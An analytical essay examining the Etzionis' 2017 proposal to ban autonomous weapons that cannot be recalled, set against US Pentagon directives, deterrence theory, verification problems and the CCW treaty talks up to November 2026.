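An enemy can also make a weapon impossible to recall. A drone that obeys every order on a test range may lose contact over the front because of jamming. The Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia had no antenna, so its operators could not have called it off, and the ban would have covered it. Distance can have the same effect as jamming. Scharre expected stealth drones deep inside enemy territory to have little or no contact with their controllers. He wrote that states could either restrict such drones to fixed targets that people had approved in advance or let them search for new ones.

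The best reply on the Etzionis' behalf is that operators can program the order to abort into the weapon before launch. Its software could end the mission after a set time or whenever the weapon leaves a set area, and then disarm the warhead. If this mechanism worked, it would prevent the weapon from killing people long after peace was made.

The ban would do less about malfunctions. If a drone with a 30-minute limit mistakes a bus for a troop carrier after five minutes, it has another 25 minutes to attack, and nobody can intervene. Engineers could instead make the drone fly home as soon as it loses contact, but the enemy could defeat it with a jammer. A compromise is to let a drone without a link attack only the targets that a person has already selected. The Pentagon had adopted a version of this rule five years before the essay.

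### What US policy has required

Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), is best known for its call for "appropriate levels of human judgment". Many people think it also requires a human in the loop. Even an Army colonel working on defences against drones said so in 2021, but according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, he was "simply wrong".

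The Etzionis quote the 2012 directive's phrase about human judgement as evidence that policymakers would not want a weapon that nobody can stop. Other clauses in the directive support this claim better. If a weapon could not complete its attacks within the time its commander intended, it had to break them off or ask an operator for instructions. Trained operators had to have clear procedures for deactivating the weapon's functions. If a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned vehicle lost contact, it was not allowed to choose targets that no authorised person had selected.

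The directive did not forbid fully autonomous weapons. Three senior officials had to approve most of them before formal development and again before fielding. The exceptions included supervised systems that defended manned bases and vehicles, as long as they did not select humans as targets. The deputy secretary of defense could waive most of the review in cases of urgent military need. Like the Etzionis, the Pentagon did not restrict early research. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet required the senior review.

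The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (January 2023) replaced this text. It added a requirement that weapons keep their attacks within an intended geographic area. It dropped the separate rule on lost communications, but still requires that semi-autonomous weapons be intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected. A fire-and-forget missile counts as semi-autonomous if its operators' tactics maximize the likelihood that its sensor will find only the chosen target. Choosing a general class of targets, such as a model of tank, does not count as selecting a target. This wording handles Scharre's missile problem much better than the Etzionis' does.

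The 2023 directive also comes closer to a recall rule. Under one of its principles for AI in weapons, the Pentagon must be able to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". For a weapon to count as operator-supervised, people must be able to stop its attacks "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The Etzionis' test doesn't require that the weapon be stopped in time. But the directive requires this only in its definition of supervised weapons, and it still lets officials approve others. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the Pentagon to make its reviews transparent and limit its use of waivers.

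In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* ordered the directive updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that, so the 2023 wording was due to change by about September. According to CADE's *White House directs faster AI adoption across US national security agencies*, the memorandum also calls for agencies to make sure that the AI they adopt is "steerable, and controllable". That wording does not guarantee that someone can always recall a weapon.

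Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, infers from the policy that US forces were not authorised to deploy offensive fully autonomous weapons, but notes that the Pentagon has never said so directly. He describes a case that the 2023 definitions leave unclear. Aerial reconnaissance detects a particular formation of tanks, and 20 minutes later a brigade launches a drone swarm against it. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. A commander with a working link to the drones could call off the attack or approve new targets. Without a link, whether the drones search for the tanks one by one depends on how the engineers interpreted the original order.

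The Pentagon is also reorganising to use more of these weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports on plans for a new command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed two months before the memo.

### Why a state might want a weapon it cannot stop

The Etzionis consider the objection that their ban is too easy, because no rational policymaker would favour a weapon that nobody can stop. They answer with an argument from *Arms and Influence* (1966), a book on deterrence by the economist Thomas Schelling.

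Suppose a government threatens severe retaliation if its neighbour's army crosses the border. Once the army has crossed, retaliating may mean a ruinous war, and the government may prefer to back down. The neighbour's leaders know that other governments have failed to carry out such threats, so they may invade anyway. But if weapons will strike back automatically and nobody can stop them, the government can't back down, and the neighbour has much less reason to risk an invasion. Limiting one's own choices in advance to make a threat credible is called precommitment.

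Schelling's argument is mainly about the decision to launch. If people still make that decision, the government can back down before any weapon leaves the ground, so being unable to recall it afterwards adds little to the threat. The Etzionis blur this point by referring to weapons without a human in the loop, which may or may not be recallable. Schelling's reasoning fits their proposed ban best when armed drones are already patrolling a border, with orders to attack anyone who crosses and no way to receive new orders.

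The Etzionis suggest that states might give up this advantage to be sure that a war will end when they agree to end it. Otherwise some bombers might still be "running loose", and could restart the fighting or malfunction and hit civilians. This isn't a very strong answer. Bombers run out of fuel, so the danger of killing after a peace comes mostly from weapons that can wait for a target, such as Captor, a US sea mine fielded in 1979 that holds a torpedo on the seabed until its sensors detect a suitable target. A government could also deal with the danger without a treaty by making its weapons shut down after a week, which would preserve most of their deterrent value during a crisis. And a government that trusts its deterrent does not expect the war to happen, so it is unlikely to care much about how the war would end.

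The risk of a false alarm would have been a better reason for the ban. If sensors misidentified a lost patrol as an invasion, the automatic response could start the war that the government had hoped to deter, and its leaders would be unable to stop the attack.

### Can anyone verify that a weapon is recallable?

The Etzionis make later limits depend on "means of verification" but do not explain what these might be. An inspector could check that a drone has a radio receiver and ask its operators to launch it and call it back. This would show only that one drone returned when called that day. Whether other drones would return depends on their software, which the owner can change after the inspector leaves. Hammes describes many loitering munitions, which circle over a battlefield until they find a target, as "essentially a software upgrade away from autonomy". A similarly small change could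 stop a weapon from responding to an order to return.

The Pentagon's 2023 directive requires its testers to check that critical safety features still work after software changes. Foreign inspectors would have to repeat such checks, which would require access to code that no army wants an adversary to read. Armies would be especially reluctant to reveal how the recall signal works, because an enemy who could imitate it could recall their weapons.

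The Etzionis rejected a ban on research because satellites could not detect violations, but their proposed ban on weapons that cannot be recalled has the same weakness. Satellite images of a drone factory would not show whether its drones can receive a recall order.

Brundage and colleagues think that hardware is more promising, because inspectors can count and track physical parts, while code is easy to copy. They mention limits on a weapon's range, payload or endurance as one possibility. A limit on endurance would suit the Etzionis' purpose fairly well, since inspectors can measure a battery or fuel tank, and a drone that can fly for only an hour could not still be attacking people a month after a ceasefire. But such a limit would also restrict drones that reliably obey a recall order, and it would not protect people from a faulty drone during that hour.

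Wreckage can also provide evidence, as the missing antenna did at Zaporizhzhia. But finding an antenna would not have proved that the drone would have obeyed an order to stop.

A government that wanted Schelling's advantage would instead need to convince its adversary that it could not recall its weapons, and outsiders would find that claim just as hard to check. The government could tell treaty inspectors that its weapons had an override while letting its adversary suspect that they did not.

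## Reception and the treaty talks since 2017

### The companion article and AI guardians

In the summer of 2017 the Etzionis returned to autonomous weapons in "Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?", an article in *Issues in Science and Technology* that covers several fears about AI. They consider a takeover by superhuman machines too speculative to justify slowing AI research, and they want a thorough study of job losses. Weapons are their main example of a specific use of AI that governments may need to limit.

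The Etzionis again sort weapons by whether a human is in, on or out of the loop, and suggest exploring a ban on "at least fully autonomous weapons". They do not mention recall in defining that term, but they count any weapon whose decisions a human can override as having a human on the loop. This ban would therefore cover much the same weapons as the one in *Military Review*.

The Etzionis also write that a pause in developing "killing machines" until countries agree on limits "seems sensible". This goes further than their 2017 essay, which leaves research and testing out of the ban. They do not explain how anyone would check that rival states had paused.

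The Etzionis proposed "AI guardians" in 2016 to oversee AI systems in general, and in the 2017 paper they apply the idea to weapons. A guardian program would keep a weapon within limits people set in advance. For example, it would prevent attacks based on a single intelligence source and attacks on sites that US forces may not target, such as mosques, schools and dams. It could also abort a mission in a split second if a child ran into the target area, which the Etzionis think only an AI system could do. People would have authority over both the weapon and its guardian, and could shut down all the weapons when the enemy surrendered.

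A guardian on board the weapon would avoid two weaknesses of the recall test, because it could react faster than a person and would keep working when an enemy jammed the radio link. How well it worked would depend on what it had to recognise. A computer can easily check a position against a list of protected sites. Spotting a child is much harder, and engineers who had software that could do it reliably could build it into the weapon's own targeting system. A separate program would still be useful if it made different mistakes from the targeting system. The Etzionis admit that the guardians would need oversight too, and that they know of no way to build a perfect system.

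A guardian would also enforce only the limits its owner chose. If the people behind the Zaporizhzhia drone had programmed a guardian for it, the guardian would probably have allowed the attack.

### The published reply

The magazine printed a reply that autumn, *Eyes on AI*, from a scholar at the Hastings Center and Yale's Interdisciplinary Center for Bioethics. The critic agrees that distant fears about superhuman AI do not justify regulating the whole field, but thinks that on weapons the Etzionis "sound out of touch with the ongoing debate". They never mention international humanitarian law. Their examples, Iron Dome and the South Korean sentry robot, are defensive systems, which the proposed bans do not focus on. According to the critic, they also present the debate as mainly about banning fully autonomous weapons. The critic thinks the central question is what kind of meaningful human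 control to require, even over machines with a human in or on the loop.

The reply concerns only the companion article. Its complaint about humanitarian law would be wrong if applied to the *Military Review* essay, where the Etzionis discuss the principle of distinction, responsibility for civilian deaths and Schmitt's argument that autonomous weapons are not unlawful in themselves. The complaint about defensive examples does apply, since they use the same two systems in the essay and add a third defensive system, Phalanx. The critic's concern that autonomous weapons might start or escalate conflicts also applies, because the Etzionis barely consider that risk in the essay.

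The point about human control is the most serious criticism of the essay. The Etzionis' test is whether anyone can stop a weapon, but it doesn't specify how much a person must know about a target before the weapon attacks it.

Other parts of the reply are less fair. In 2017 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots was itself demanding a ban on fully autonomous weapons, although it defined them by the lack of meaningful human control. The critic also accuses the Etzionis of suggesting that a ban would interfere with robots that clear mines or rescue the wounded. They had instead asked whether it is ethical to send a person on a dangerous mission that a robot could carry out just as well. They then imagined wars fought entirely by machines, in which the country whose machines won would count as the winner.

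### How others have used the essay

Few writers have criticised the *Military Review* essay directly. Military staff college students and university teachers have used it mainly as a source for lists of the weapons' advantages. These appear in the opening pages, and readers who stop there miss the ban that the essay goes on to propose.

The Atlas Society, which promotes the philosophy of Ayn Rand, misread the essay in a summary it published in 2020. The society wrote that limits on even some autonomous weapons may be impossible, but the Etzionis are more hopeful and think a narrow ban is worth exploring.

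### Oren Etzioni's broader rule

Oren Etzioni later proposed a much broader restriction on his own. In a September 2017 *New York Times* article, he introduced three guidelines for regulating AI. *Should AI Technology Be Regulated?*, which he wrote for Communications of the ACM in 2018, lists five, and the first is "Don't weaponize AI". He quotes a letter to the United Nations in which Elon Musk and other technology leaders warned that autonomous weapons would make wars larger and too fast for people to comprehend. Etzioni agrees with Musk on this point, although he calls him an alarmist about AI in general.

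Taken literally, Etzioni's rule would forbid Ukrainian drones that steer themselves to a target the pilot has chosen, and perhaps many missile defences. It makes no exception for weapons that someone can recall. It also goes further than the 2015 open letter, which he had signed.

Oren Etzioni does not explain how to persuade rival states to follow the rule, a problem he and his father had treated as central a year earlier. He expects existing regulators, such as the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Homeland Security, to use his guidelines, but neither agency decides which weapons the Pentagon buys.

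Etzioni still thinks that governments should regulate the uses of AI and leave research alone, but he is firmer than before about responsibility. His second guideline is that nobody may escape blame by claiming that "the AI did it", because the owner, operator or builder must make sure that the system hurts no one. This means that someone is always at fault, though it doesn't settle whom to blame for a particular attack, which the essay treats as a hard question.

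### Wallach's plan for a partial ban

The ethicist Wendell Wallach published a ten-point plan in *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Communications of the ACM, May 2017), which appeared at about the same time as the essay. He says he has long supported a ban, but he sees many of the same obstacles as the Etzionis. Engineers can add autonomy to almost any weapon, and an army could easily hide it from inspectors.

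Wallach therefore suggests that states start with a moral principle, that machines should not make life-and-death decisions about humans, and settle the marginal cases later. A designated member of the armed forces would have to authorise, in real time, each attack that might kill people. Giving the order in advance would not be enough, nor would supervising a weapon that can attack without permission. States could make exceptions, such as for defences against unmanned incoming missiles, but any state that wanted one would have to ensure that the weapon was controllable. He also looks for cases on which nearly everyone could agree, such as autonomous systems that can launch nuclear warheads.

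Wallach's plan is much stricter than the Etzionis'. He imagines loading Big Dog, a four-legged robot, with explosives and sending it to a military outpost. While it travels, the outpost becomes a makeshift hospital for injured civilians. A strong standard of human control would require someone to inspect the site just before the explosion. The Etzionis would allow the robot as long as somebody could call it back, even if nobody had heard about the hospital. However, Wallach concedes that his example resembles a cruise missile, which commanders can do little to redirect after launch. Existing missiles would therefore have trouble meeting his standard too.

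Wallach also does not share the Etzionis' assumption that every rival must comply with a ban. He expects states to violate one, perhaps more often than they violate the bans on chemical and biological weapons, but thinks it would still slow an arms race and justify punishing offenders. He points out that Iraq's and Syria's use of banned weapons did not lead other states to adopt them. This is good evidence against the Etzionis' assumption, although it may not apply to drones, which are far more useful to a modern army than poison gas.

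Hammes, Anderson and Waxman oppose a treaty. The Etzionis share much of their scepticism about broad bans, but still want states to try to reach a binding agreement on a few weapons.

### From a ban to two tiers

In Geneva, the talks moved towards banning some autonomous weapons and regulating the rest. In 2023 the CCW states asked their group of experts to formulate elements of an "instrument", without deciding what kind. The Netherlands, which chaired the group, produced a series of drafts from 2024. The British group Article 36 (2025) described the rules in one draft as two-tier. That draft called for "context-appropriate human control and judgement".

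The Campaign also moved beyond its 2017 demand for a ban. By October 2026 its executive director, Nicole van Rooijen, was calling for a binding treaty to "prohibit and regulate" autonomous weapons, as Løvold (2026) reports in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*. The Etzionis also wanted to ban one class of weapons and perhaps limit others later, but the Campaign wants the ban and the limits in the same treaty and does not consider an abort switch enough.

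In a working paper for the experts' last session, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) recommended rules that depend on a weapon's target. It would ban autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly, and allow others to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. An autonomous drone that targeted soldiers would therefore be illegal even if its operators could recall it at any moment.

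Support for negotiations grew as the drafts developed. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later the number had passed 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The Campaign, now called Stop Killer Robots (2026), noted that 66 of these states were parties to the CCW and so could take part in its decisions.

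The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026, but only after some of its content had been removed. NV, citing the *Washington Post*, reported in *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026) that American and Russian negotiators had removed provisions on ethics and oversight. Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), complained that the report did not fully reflect the progress made in the talks, but thought it sufficient for starting negotiations.

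### What the drafts require about stopping a weapon

In the September report, the experts define a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. This definition does not depend on whether anyone can stop the weapon, so a drone that chose its own targets would count even if its operator could always recall it.

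The word "capable" would also seem to cover a sentry gun with an automatic mode, even while a soldier was controlling it. Aurel Sari, a legal scholar, raises a different problem in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). Armies increasingly connect sensors, software and weapons in networks, and different parts may work together in each attack, so lawyers may be unable to tell in advance which combination counts as the weapon. This would also complicate the Etzionis' test, because an order that stopped one drone might not stop the network from sending that drone's target to another.

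An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, came closer to the Etzionis' requirement. It contained a clause on deactivating a weapon in time, having it destroy itself, or both. Self-destruction could work even under jamming, and the call for timely deactivation goes further than the Etzionis' test. But the expert group had agreed on the draft only provisionally.

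### The November 2026 review conference

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted the CCW's review conference to start negotiations on a binding protocol. They proposed 25 days of talks in 2027 and a draft by the end of the year. In October, Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, suggested a slower timetable, with 15 days of talks in each of 2027 and 2028. Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026) also reports that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject on 29 October. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted negotiations to begin before the end of 2026.

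The conference opened on 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. It also kept out observers, including the European Union, so delegates continued informally. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. In *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, Stanciuc (2026) cites two EU diplomats who told Politico that South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel were among the other countries resisting binding rules. France wanted a document with both binding and non-binding parts. By the middle of the week, Stop Killer Robots was counting supporters in its *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but the consensus rule allowed any one country to block them.

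Løvold (2026) describes the final night in detail in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. He writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, a group that supports a treaty, so his judgement of the outcome is partisan. At about two in the morning on Saturday, 21 November, delegates were considering a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. An hour later, negotiators announced a deal.

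States adopted a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", which may or may not be binding, and a group of experts will report back in 2028. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could see the glass as half full or half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". The campaigners' disappointment seems justified, since states had already spent three years formulating elements of an instrument, and the new mandate does not commit them to turning those elements into law.

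The Etzionis hoped that a narrow ban would be easier to agree on than a broad one. The conference did not test this directly, because the seven countries had not specified which weapons to ban. But if Russia would not accept any mention of prohibitions, narrowing the ban to weapons that nobody can stop would not have removed its objection. A clause on deactivation might still be adopted as a voluntary guideline.

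Washington and Beijing spoke more favorably of human control that month. In its account of a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, China called for keeping AI "always under human control." US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced an agreement that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement.

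Løvold concludes that supporters of binding rules will now have to pursue them outside the CCW, as earlier campaigners did with landmines and cluster munitions. Russia and the United States could not veto a treaty negotiated elsewhere, but they would not have to join it. If Russia stayed out, the Etzionis' reasoning implies that countries that feared a Russian attack would be unwilling to give up the weapons. Wallach's argument for a ban is less vulnerable to this objection, because he expects a ban to stigmatise the weapons even if some states ignore it.
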